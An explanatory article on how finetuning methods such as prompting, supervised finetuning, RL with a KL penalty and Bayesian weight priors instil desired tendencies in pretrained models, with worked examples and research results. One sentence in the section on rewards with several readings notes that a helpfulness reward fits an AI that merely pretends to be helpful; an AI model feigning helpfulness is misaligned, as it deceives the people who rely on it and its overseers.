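# Choosing a finetuning strategy to instil desired priors in pretrained foundation models

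## What does it mean to project a prior onto a pretrained model?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining, its first and longest round of training, teaches it to continue almost any text in the manner of its training data. Developers usually want something narrower, such as an assistant that answers questions and admits when it cannot. They can ask for this in the prompt, which is the text they give the model, or they can finetune the model, which means training it further to change its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it).

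Practitioners use "prior" to mean what a model tends to say, do or believe before it has any evidence about the particular case. The idea of projecting "desired priors" onto a foundation model comes from *Modern AI is Domestification*, an essay by the robotics researcher Ted Xiao, published on 27 May 2023 in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Xiao used "prior amplification" to mean strengthening the good tendencies in a model's training data and suppressing the bad ones, and ended the essay by asking which finetuning strategy does this best.

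### From pretraining to post-training

Developers now build a language model in three stages, with each later stage starting from the weights the previous one produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's technical report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a current example with 375 billion weights. In pretraining, the team trained the model to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. In mid-training, the model still learned to predict the next token, but on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, instructions and records of AI agents at work.

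In post-training, the team changed the training task itself. They used reinforcement learning (RL) to train five versions of the model, each for a different field, such as search or tool use. In RL, the model generates its own attempts at a task, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The team then merged the five versions by combining their weights, identified what the merged model still did badly, and fixed it with supervised finetuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs token by token.

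Mid-training is a less settled term than pretraining or post-training. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the word first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the stage as a bridge between the other two. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) gives a definition that is easier to apply, calling it a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training that mixes more specialised data with general data. In the paper's tests on a model of one billion weights, a mid-training mix with 20% code cut the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) from 2.17 to 1.89 after later finetuning on Python. A mix with 5% general instruction data did not change the loss. Mid-training seems to help mainly when its data resemble the data used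 in the next stage.

How developers divide training into stages affects what they can expect from the last one. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 finetuned with less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. OpenAI reasoned that so little finetuning could teach little that was new, and mostly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had. The supervised stage of the largest K2-Horizon model is about the same relative size, at 330 billion tokens or 2.2% of pretraining. But its mid-training, which already contains instructions and agent records, comes to another 12.6%, so the argument that training after pretraining is too small to teach much is weaker than it was in 2022.

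### Why a base model mirrors its data

The base model is the pretrained model before any finetuning. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example of its behaviour in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might turn to the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a random web page.

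Pretraining is what statisticians call density estimation: it produces a model whose distribution over texts approximates that of the training texts (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The training objective has no term for what the user wants, so a model can fail to do what the user wants without malfunctioning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, compares the base model to an author who can write many characters, drawn from real people, fiction and earlier AI systems. A prompt laid out as a conversation with a helpful assistant makes helpful continuations probable, but the model can still produce the other characters.

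A pretrained model does not match its data perfectly. Kalai and colleagues prove that base models will produce some errors even if the training texts contain none. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, they expect the rate of false answers to be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the data, so if 20% of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes how errors also accumulate as a model writes, so that its output grows more random than the text it learned from.

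### Policies, rollouts and KL divergence

Comparing finetuning methods requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning. A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the model during training. Training is on-policy when it uses outputs from the model being trained, and off-policy when the outputs come from another source, such as a human writer or a different model. An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the training examples, such as a legal question in Arabic for a model finetuned on English customer emails.

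The Gradient essay explains that on-policy feedback tells the model how good its own best attempt was, while off-policy feedback tells it how good some other attempt would have been. Xiao illustrates this with an example from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about when ChatGPT should answer with confidence and when it should hedge. A person who writes model answers in advance cannot settle this, because the right answer depends on what the model has stored. A confident answer is good training if the model has stored the fact, but otherwise it trains the model to make things up. Scoring the model's own attempts avoids this problem, at least in principle, because a confident error can then score lower than an honest hedge.

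The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With a fixed target distribution p and a model q, it comes in two directions:

Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ (ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ)

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ (ln qᵢ − ln pᵢ)

Forward KL weights each outcome by how often the target produces it, and reverse KL weights it by how often the model does. Suppose half the replies to one kind of question in the training texts are civil and half are rude, so the target distribution is p = (0.5, 0.5). A model that replies civilly nine times in ten then has a forward KL of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

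| Model's share of civil replies | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | infinite | 0.69 |

Pretraining minimises the forward KL from the corpus to the model. The bottom row shows why the base model keeps its rude replies. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model that gave no probability to something in the corpus would incur an infinite penalty. A developer may want a model that gives civil replies 99% of the time, but that model would score poorly on the pretraining objective. The reverse KL in this example is at most 0.69, even for a model that drops half of what the corpus contains.

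The reverse KL gives the larger penalty in the opposite case, when the model in training often does what the target almost never does. If the target is now a teacher model that is civil 99% of the time, and the model in training is still civil only half the time, the forward KL is 0.64 and the reverse KL is 1.61.

Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering (the model spreads over everything the target does) and reverse KL mode-seeking (it concentrates on something the target does often). The choice of direction tends to go with the choice of data. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that minimising forward KL amounts to ordinary supervised learning on a teacher's samples, whereas reverse KL is an average over the student's own outputs. Some methods use both. *UOPD* (2026), which trains agents with a teacher's help, applies reverse KL to the student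 actions it keeps and forward KL to the teacher's corrections. However, both divergences reach zero when the model matches the target exactly, and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) ties the difference in preferred solutions to cases where the model is not flexible enough to do so.

### Three meanings of "desired prior"

Developers may use "desired prior" to mean a tendency to behave in a certain way, a belief about the world, or a prior in the formal Bayesian sense. A method that instils one of these may not instil the others.

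A behavioural tendency is a property of the policy. Examples are the share of civil replies in the table and the habit of hedging when the model lacks the answer. Xiao mostly has such tendencies in mind.

A model's belief is the probability it gives, across many contexts, to a statement and its implications. For example, a company might want its model to treat a certain medicine as withdrawn from sale, whether the question is about dosage, prices or the history of the manufacturer. Beliefs can also change a model's behaviour without any demonstration of that behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it did so in German, although the training had included no examples of this.

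A Bayesian prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses that a statistician fixes before looking at the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicted the data, then rescales the results so they sum to one. The hypotheses can be settings of a network's weights. Someone who expects good weights to lie near the pretrained ones can express this as a bell curve centred on the pretrained weights, which in practice becomes a penalty for moving far from them during finetuning. The looser senses of "prior" are mathematically related to this one, because under some finetuning objectives the best policy is a reweighted version of the old policy, which acts as the prior.

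The hypotheses can also be about the Assistant, the character whose lines the model writes when a user talks to it. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about what sort of character this is. They cite a model that, after training on archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states. On their reading, the training had raised the probability that the Assistant lives in the nineteenth century. If that is right, training the model to use archaic names also gave it a belief about the United States, through a hypothesis that nobody wrote into the data. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account of AI assistants is.

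### The 2023 decision list

The Gradient essay sorts methods of prior amplification into five families. Prompting words the input to resemble the better part of the training data. Supervised finetuning trains the model on a smaller set of examples with the desired properties. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate reward model on people's preferences to score outputs, then trains the main model to score well. AI feedback replaces the human judges with an existing AI model, on the grounds that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Synthetic data generation uses existing models to write the training examples.

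Xiao finds no method superior everywhere and offers four questions for choosing among them:

1. Does the original training data already contain all the capabilities and priors the developer wants? If so, try prompting. If not, finetune.
2. Is it easy to source a finetuning dataset? If so, try SFT. If not, try RLHF or AI feedback.
3. Is compute plentiful? If so, finetune the whole model. If not, use parameter-efficient finetuning, which freezes most of the network and trains a small number of weights.
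4. Are existing AI models good enough to generate the desired outputs, or at least to verify them? If they can generate them, create synthetic data. If they can only verify them, use AI feedback or let the model review its own work. If they can do neither, stay with RLHF.

This was a reasonable answer in 2023, and later evidence tests every line of it. The first line is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Xiao mentions a popular hypothesis that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of them to use. OpenAI had taken much the same view of InstructGPT. If that is right, a developer whose model lacks a capability has little to gain from finetuning, yet the list recommends it. The hypothesis gives a better explanation of how finetuning changes behaviour than of how it could add skills. The pretraining corpus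 already contains both civil and rude replies, so finetuning only has to shift the balance. Such a shift can have a large effect. OpenAI's human raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Developers also now run these methods in sequence, although the list presents them as alternatives. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes SFT to establish the desired behaviours, then a short round of preference training because SFT had left the models prone to endless repetition, then RL on tasks that a program can check. The K2 Team put RL before SFT for its largest model. Developers like these have to decide what to use each method for and in what order to apply them.

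Finally, the four questions cover only the developer's resources, namely data, compute and a competent judge. They don't cover how a method affects the model's existing abilities, or how the model will behave on inputs unlike its training examples. A developer who wanted to change a belief would also get the same advice as one who wanted to change a tone of voice.

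## How does finetuning combine the desired prior with the one already there?

Finetuning starts from a model that already gives every possible reply some probability, so the result depends on how the method weighs the old distribution against the new aim. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the form common in RLHF, there is an exact formula for how the reward reweights the old model's probabilities. The target in supervised finetuning does not include the old model.

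### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

In RLHF, a developer trains the model to earn a high score from a reward model while staying close to its original distribution. Write base(x) for the probability the base model gives to an output x, new(x) for the probability after finetuning, and r(x) for the reward. Training tries to maximise

J = Σ new(x)·r(x) − β·KL(new‖base)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a reverse KL with the base model as its target. The developer sets β, the amount of reward deducted for each unit of divergence from the base model.

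Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best possible model looks like under this objective. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J = −β·Σ new(x)·[ln new(x) − ln base(x) − r(x)/β]

The last two terms in the brackets are minus the logarithm of base(x)·exp(r(x)/β). These products do not sum to one over all outputs, so divide each by their total, Z, to get a proper distribution:

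target(x) = base(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J = −β·KL(new‖target) + β·ln Z

Z does not depend on the new model, so the best new model is the one that makes the KL divergence zero. That model is the target itself, new(x) ∝ base(x)·exp(r(x)/β).

This formula has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the factor exp(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence for each output, and the finetuned model is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues give an example where the formula is literally Bayes' rule. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then the factor is that probability, and the formula gives the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

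### A worked example

Suppose a user asks something the model does not know. The base model guesses in 90% of its replies, admits in 9% that it doesn't know, and in the other 1% admits this and refers the user to someone who would know. A reward model scores the guess 0 and both honest replies 1. With β = 0.5, the factor for an honest reply is exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39, and the factor for a guess is 1. Multiplying each base probability by its factor gives 0.900 for the guess, 0.665 for the admission and 0.074 for the referral. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.639, gives the fourth column below.

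| Reply | Base model | Reward | RL optimum, β = 0.5 | RL optimum, β = 0.2 | SFT optimum, referrals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.90 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.057 | 0 |
| Admission | 0.09 | 1 | 0.406 | 0.849 | 0 |
| Referral | 0.01 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 1 |

At β = 0.5, the best policy still guesses more than half the time. A model that never guessed would earn the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the base model would be at least 2.30, giving a penalty of at least 1.15, which exceeds the reward. At β = 0.2, the penalty for the same divergence is smaller, and the evidence favours an honest reply by 148 to 1 instead of 7.4 to 1. This easily outweighs the base model's tendency to guess.

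Admissions outnumber referrals by 9 to 1 in the base model and in both RL columns. RL preserves this ratio because the two replies earn the same reward, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. The same holds for any replies that earn equal reward: the base model's preference between them is unchanged. Multiplication also leaves a zero at zero, so no reward can introduce a reply that the base model never gives. Ordinary language models give every text a nonzero probability, so in practice the obstacle is that a desired reply may be extremely rare.

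### Prompts and filters as conditioning

A prompt can be read as the same kind of update with all-or-nothing evidence. It rules out every text that lacks the prompt's tokens, and the remaining texts keep their relative probabilities. Sampling from the updated distribution is easy because the model only has to continue from those tokens.

Many conditions a developer cares about, such as "a text that people would rate as positive" or "a transcript of a legal game of chess", do not take the form of fixed words. A reward can express these conditions, and it can also imitate a prompt by assigning a high value to text with the right words in the right places. In principle, finetuning can therefore impose any condition a prompt can, as well as many others.

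A developer can also impose a condition by filtering the model's replies. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear, where the filter removes every reply with a curse word and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the worked example, filtering out the guesses leaves 90% admissions and 10% referrals, and the RL optimum approaches the same split as β approaches zero. Filtering needs no training, but the model has to write ten replies on average for each one that passes.

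Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit of the Bayesian view as separating the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. The target may misstate what people want, or the training may fail to reach a good target. Some targets are easy to state but very hard to reach. For example, it is simple to check whether a text opens with the prime factors of a given large number, but a model that cannot factor the number would almost never write such a text, so there would be almost no correct samples to filter for or reward.

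### What supervised finetuning does instead

SFT minimises the forward KL from the distribution of the training examples to the model. If every example is a referral, the target is 100% referrals, and the base model's 90% probability of guessing does not appear in the objective. The loss starts at −ln 0.01, or 4.6, because the base model refers 1% of the time, and it reaches zero only when the model always refers. If half the examples were admissions and half were referrals, the optimal model would give each half the time, so the developer's data determine the ratio between the two honest replies.

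This is why SFT can add outputs that the base model almost never gives. SFT and RL differ from the first training step. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each kind of reply and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax, as language models do for tokens. An SFT step on a referral raises the referral's score in proportion to 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. The average RL step raises it in proportion to the referral's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.01 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.009. The RL increase is therefore about a hundred times smaller. The same RL step also raises the score of the more common admission nine times as much as the referral's.

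However, SFT needs someone to supply the referrals. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), on training models to reason, notes that minimising forward KL requires samples from the ideal distribution, which are not available. SFT uses outputs from people or other models instead, and the model learns their flaws too. RL needs only the model's own outputs and a way to score them.

The base model still affects the result of SFT because training starts from its weights. A short training run leaves much of the old behaviour in place, and the objective does not specify behaviour on inputs the examples don't cover.

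### Where training departs from the formula

RL training seldom reaches the optimum in practice, partly because it learns from samples. In an example where a referral earns a reward of 1 and any other reply earns 0, a β of about 0.11 gives an optimum with 99% referrals if the base model gives one referral in a hundred replies. If the base model gives one in a million, a β of about 0.054 has the same optimum, but the model would have to write about a million replies, on average, before it produced a referral to reward.

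The penalty also does little to protect rare replies, since reverse KL stays low when a model drops them. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, as long as the base model already used them. In the worked example with β = 0.2, the best policy scores 0.55 on the full objective and the best policy that never gives a referral scores 0.53, a gap that noise in training could easily hide.

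*SAGE* (2026) starts from the same formula, for tasks whose answers a program can check, and reports that RL makes common solutions more likely and rare ones less likely, so the model explores little beyond what the base model already does. The formula explains only part of this. At the exact optimum, a rare reply that earns the full reward becomes more likely, as the referral does in the table, although the admission gains nine times as much probability. If correct but rare replies become rarer, training must have missed the optimum.

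Without a KL penalty, the objective no longer depends on the base model. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which output became repetitive or less fluent. They also note that Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward KL and is not RL, performs about as well as RL with a KL penalty. From this they argue that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, and that reward maximisation is the wrong way to think about RLHF.

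*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same cause but presents the KL penalty as a poor remedy, because it only counteracts the collapse and needs careful tuning. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the worked example, this would produce no guesses and equal numbers of admissions and referrals. Adding a KL penalty to this objective would pull the model back towards the base model's 9 to 1 ratio. Which result is better depends on whether the developer trusts the base model's preference between equally rewarded replies.

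*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through a theoretical analysis of planning tasks. The KL penalty preserves diversity and helps generalisation when the base model is capable, but when the base model is weak, the penalty suppresses valid steps to which that model gives low probability. The paper suggests that this is why studies have disagreed about whether the penalty helps.

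The penalty may also matter less than the formula implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the base. It cites experiments in which the penalty raised the reward model's score at the same distance but did not improve what the score was meant to measure. Stopping early also keeps the model near its prior, but the exact Bayesian result probably does not hold for it. Korbak and colleagues note that their account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives developers little help in choosing settings such as β.

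### One reward, several readings

Developers can score a model's outputs for only a small sample of inputs. Its behaviour on the rest depends on how the network generalises, so even a model that reached the optimum on every scored output could behave in ways its developer didn't expect on other inputs.

Suppose a developer rewards text with positive sentiment. The rewarded texts fit a world where people are kinder than the pretraining data suggested, but they fit a world where the law restricts what people may write equally well. A model that generalised as if people were kinder would write more stories about people helping each other, while one that generalised as if writing were restricted might write fewer, because a censored society suggests little trust between people. Similarly, a reward for helpfulness fits both an AI that is helpful and one that pretends to be.

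If both readings predict the rewarded texts equally well, then by Bayes' rule the odds between them stay the same as after pretraining, just as the odds between admissions and referrals stayed at 9 to 1. The reward then raises the probability of the sentiment the developer wanted, but the base model's prior determines what that sentiment implies. SFT has the same problem, as in the experiment with archaic bird names. A developer can change the odds only with training examples that one reading predicts better than the other, which requires thinking of both readings first.

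### Priors over the weights

A developer can also write a prior over the weights directly into the training loss. By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights w are those that minimise

loss(w) = −ln p(data | w) − ln p(w)

The first term is the usual training loss and the second is the prior. Many developers already use a crude prior of this kind called weight decay, which penalises large weights and is equivalent to a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. Weight decay uses no information from pretraining. Ordinary finetuning uses the pretrained weights as a starting point, but a good enough optimiser would reach much the same solution from any start.

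Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, built a more informative prior for image models. They continued pretraining for a short time with a modified learning rate and recorded how the weights moved. From these records they fitted a Gaussian with mean μ, the average weights, and covariance Σ, which describes the directions in which the weights varied. They then multiplied Σ by a number λ, chosen on held-out data from the new task, and finetuned with the penalty

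(w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ) / 2λ

This penalty is small for moving the weights in directions that pretraining left unconstrained and large in directions that it constrained tightly. The factor λ is included because certainty about the best weights for the old task does not carry over to the new one. Setting λ too low, which gives pretraining too much influence, hurt accuracy far more than setting it too high.

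The preprint of *Pre-Train Your Loss* gives the percentage of errors on CIFAR-10, a task of sorting small photographs into ten classes. The results in the last column come from averaging the predictions of ten sets of weights sampled from the posterior.

| Training images | Ordinary finetuning | Learned prior | Learned prior, ten networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6 | 75.9 | 73.8 |
| 1,000 | 36.8 | 26.8 | 21.6 |
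| 50,000 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 |

The prior helps most when there is some data but not much, and its advantage nearly disappears at 50,000 images, as one would expect from Bayes' rule. Using the prior also took little extra compute. In the published version, fitting it took about a quarter of one pass over the pretraining images, tuning λ added a seventh to the finetuning time, and finetuning with the penalty took no extra compute. Averaging ten networks makes every later prediction take about ten times as much compute.

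These were small networks by current standards. For language models, researchers have mostly applied the idea to LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient finetuning that trains small added matrices, and put the probability distribution over those matrices only. They usually aim to improve calibration, meaning that a model should be right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian-LoRA* that calibration errors fell by up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion weights, while training took about 1.2 times the computing resources of standard LoRA.

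Much simpler methods may achieve a good part of this. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared several Bayesian versions of LoRA with temperature scaling, which fits a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. Temperature scaling was often competitive on the kind of test that most earlier work had used. Some of those tests also leave little room for finetuning to improve accuracy. On one set of science questions, finetuning raised it from 91.2% to 91.8%. On a different dataset, the differences between the methods shrank as the training set grew.

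A prior over weights can also encode a behaviour the developer wants. In *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) designed a prior that favours weights that make the model uncertain about inputs unlike its training data. On image and text classification, models finetuned with this prior were better calibrated, and better at choosing when to withhold an answer and at detecting unfamiliar inputs. This uncertainty resembles the hedging that developers want from an assistant, but the result may not carry over to a model that writes free text, because a classifier only picks from a fixed list of labels.

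### Starting noise in robot models

Robotics researchers use "prior" in another sense. Many robot models generate a movement by starting from random noise and transforming it, step by step, into a sequence of actions. The prior is the distribution of that noise, normally a plain Gaussian. It is neither a belief about weights nor a tendency in the finished model's behaviour. In earlier work on models trained from scratch, a starting distribution closer to sensible movements had helped.

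Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *The Gaussian Is Enough*, tested whether an informed starting distribution also helps when finetuning pretrained robot models. They compared seven starting distributions across three models, with more than 100,000 simulated trials and 1,250 on real two-armed robots. In one experiment, they built a very good starting point by finetuning a model on half the demonstrations and using its half-finished actions in place of noise. These actions were about three times closer to the correct ones than Gaussian noise was. Starting from them raised the average success rate of a model trained from scratch from about 18% to 28%. When a pretrained model was finetuned instead, the advantage disappeared. The informed start had the lowest success rate of the seven, though the difference from the Gaussian was not statistically significant.

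The team then varied the amount of finetuning data on eight simulated tasks. With a quarter of the demonstrations or more, no alternative beat the Gaussian. With only 5%, or roughly 10 to 20 demonstrations per task, one alternative succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the Gaussian. On the real robots, three of the four alternatives did about as well as the Gaussian, and the fourth did worse.

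A likely reason is that the model learns to turn whatever noise it receives into the demonstrated actions. The demonstrations set the target, as in SFT, and the noise is only the starting point. In RL with a KL penalty, by contrast, the base model is part of the target, so more training does not remove its influence. Xu and colleagues found that the finetuned models produced similar actions from different kinds of noise, even though their encoders, the parts that process camera images and instructions, had changed by very different amounts. Training the encoder well mattered much more than the choice of noise. When they cut the encoder's learning rate to a tenth of that used for the rest of the model, success in simulation fell from 56–59% to 41–43%, whichever of three noise distributions they used.

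## When is a prompt enough, and when must the weights change?

A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can only bring out patterns the model has already learned, while finetuning can sometimes add new ones. The choice between them depends on how much of the desired behaviour the base model already has, and researchers disagree about how much it usually has.

### What a prompt can select

The Gradient essay uses chess to illustrate prompting. Players with higher Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) make stronger moves, and a model trained on games by both strong and weak players learns this correlation. Stating in the prompt that the players have high ratings therefore makes strong moves more probable. A request to "play like a chess AI" is too general to help much. A request to play at a rating of 9,000 is specific, but no player has that rating, so the training data contains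 no games that show how such a player would move.

Patterns that are merely rare in the training data cause a milder version of the same problem. Facts missing from the data are different, because a developer can write them into the prompt. That works for a price list, but the text has to accompany every request, which is impractical for a company's entire document archive.

Long interactions are even harder to control with a prompt. Xiao points out that many polite political discussions on internet forums turn toxic, and far fewer then become polite again. A model that has learned this pattern will turn toxic more easily than it becomes polite again. If each reply had a 1% chance of turning toxic and the model never recovered, 63% of conversations would be toxic after 100 replies. Xiao argues from the nature of the data and gives no measurements of how often models do this.

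### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The hypothesis Xiao mentions, that nearly all of a model's abilities come from pretraining, is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *LIMA*, and argued that alignment (here, finetuning a model to be an assistant) teaches the model which style and format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to align a model.

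"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that finetuning mainly teaches it the style and format of its answers. The researchers finetuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. The workers judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than Alpaca, a model of the same size finetuned on 52,000 examples.

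These results show that a small dataset can teach a model to answer like an assistant. They are weaker evidence about capabilities, since people comparing two answers to everyday requests can reward tone and layout as well as substance. Some behaviours also needed more examples than LIMA had. LIMA was trained on only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and it responded safely to six of ten test prompts with malicious intent.

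Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to do without finetuning. They had Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 requests and checked, token by token, what the base model would have written next. The base model's top choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and its top three choices included that token 92.2% of the time. Most of the large differences were in stylistic or cautionary words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". But this comparison understates the effect of finetuning, because the base model always continued text that the chat model had started. For example, a base model can easily complete a refusal once the chat model has begun the answer with an apology.

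The team then wrote a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, with general instructions and three example answers in the style of an assistant. OpenAI's models graded the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table gives the average grades.

| Base model | Plain prompt | Prompt with three examples | Finetuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
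| Llama-2, 70 billion weights | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The prompt matched or beat finetuning on the two stronger base models. But all the open models, prompted or finetuned, were weaker than OpenAI's at coding and mathematics, and Lin and colleagues accept that those tasks may still require finetuning.

### How much finetuning adds

Later tests focused more on tasks with right and wrong answers, and their results support the hypothesis less. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) call it "at best, an over-simplification". They found that scores in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions kept rising with the number of finetuning examples, following a power law. Finetuning also made models better at using new knowledge.

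*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a model can gain from changes to its final layer alone, which converts its internal state into token probabilities. Such changes reproduced much of alignment's effect on safety and toxic language, but fell clearly short of it in mathematics.

Part of the disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure it by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the pretrained model's help. The model's own weights don't count towards that length, but any prompt, training examples or extra weights the program needs do. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program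 of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program that short could hardly have taught the model arithmetic, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer ones added little. This fits the finding that scores keep rising slowly with more data, since the first large gain needs very little information and the last few points may need a great deal. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small training sets among medium ones, and added weights among the longest. A prompt can therefore bring out most of an existing ability with little added information, but usually not all of it. The measure excludes the compute used to find the program, which may be large even when the program is short.

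### Does RL add abilities or make them more reliable?

A similar dispute concerns RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on tasks whose answers a program can check. Researchers agree that RLVR makes models more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but they disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems that the base model could not.

Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice p is unknown, so researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate the chance as

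1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. RL has therefore raised pass@1 from 16% to 45%. With 100 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and solves the second with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87, so its pass@100 is 93%, while the RL model's is 50%. The base model has the higher pass@k from seven attempts onward.

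Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported such crossovers in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| RL training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
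|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given enough attempts, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success, because when the team read a base model's solutions to 25 school problems it rarely got right, they found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Adding a small KL penalty made pass@128 much lower, although the penalty might be expected to preserve the base model's range. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

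One reply is that RL needs longer training. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL project trained for much longer and found lasting gains on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems, but plateaus on others.

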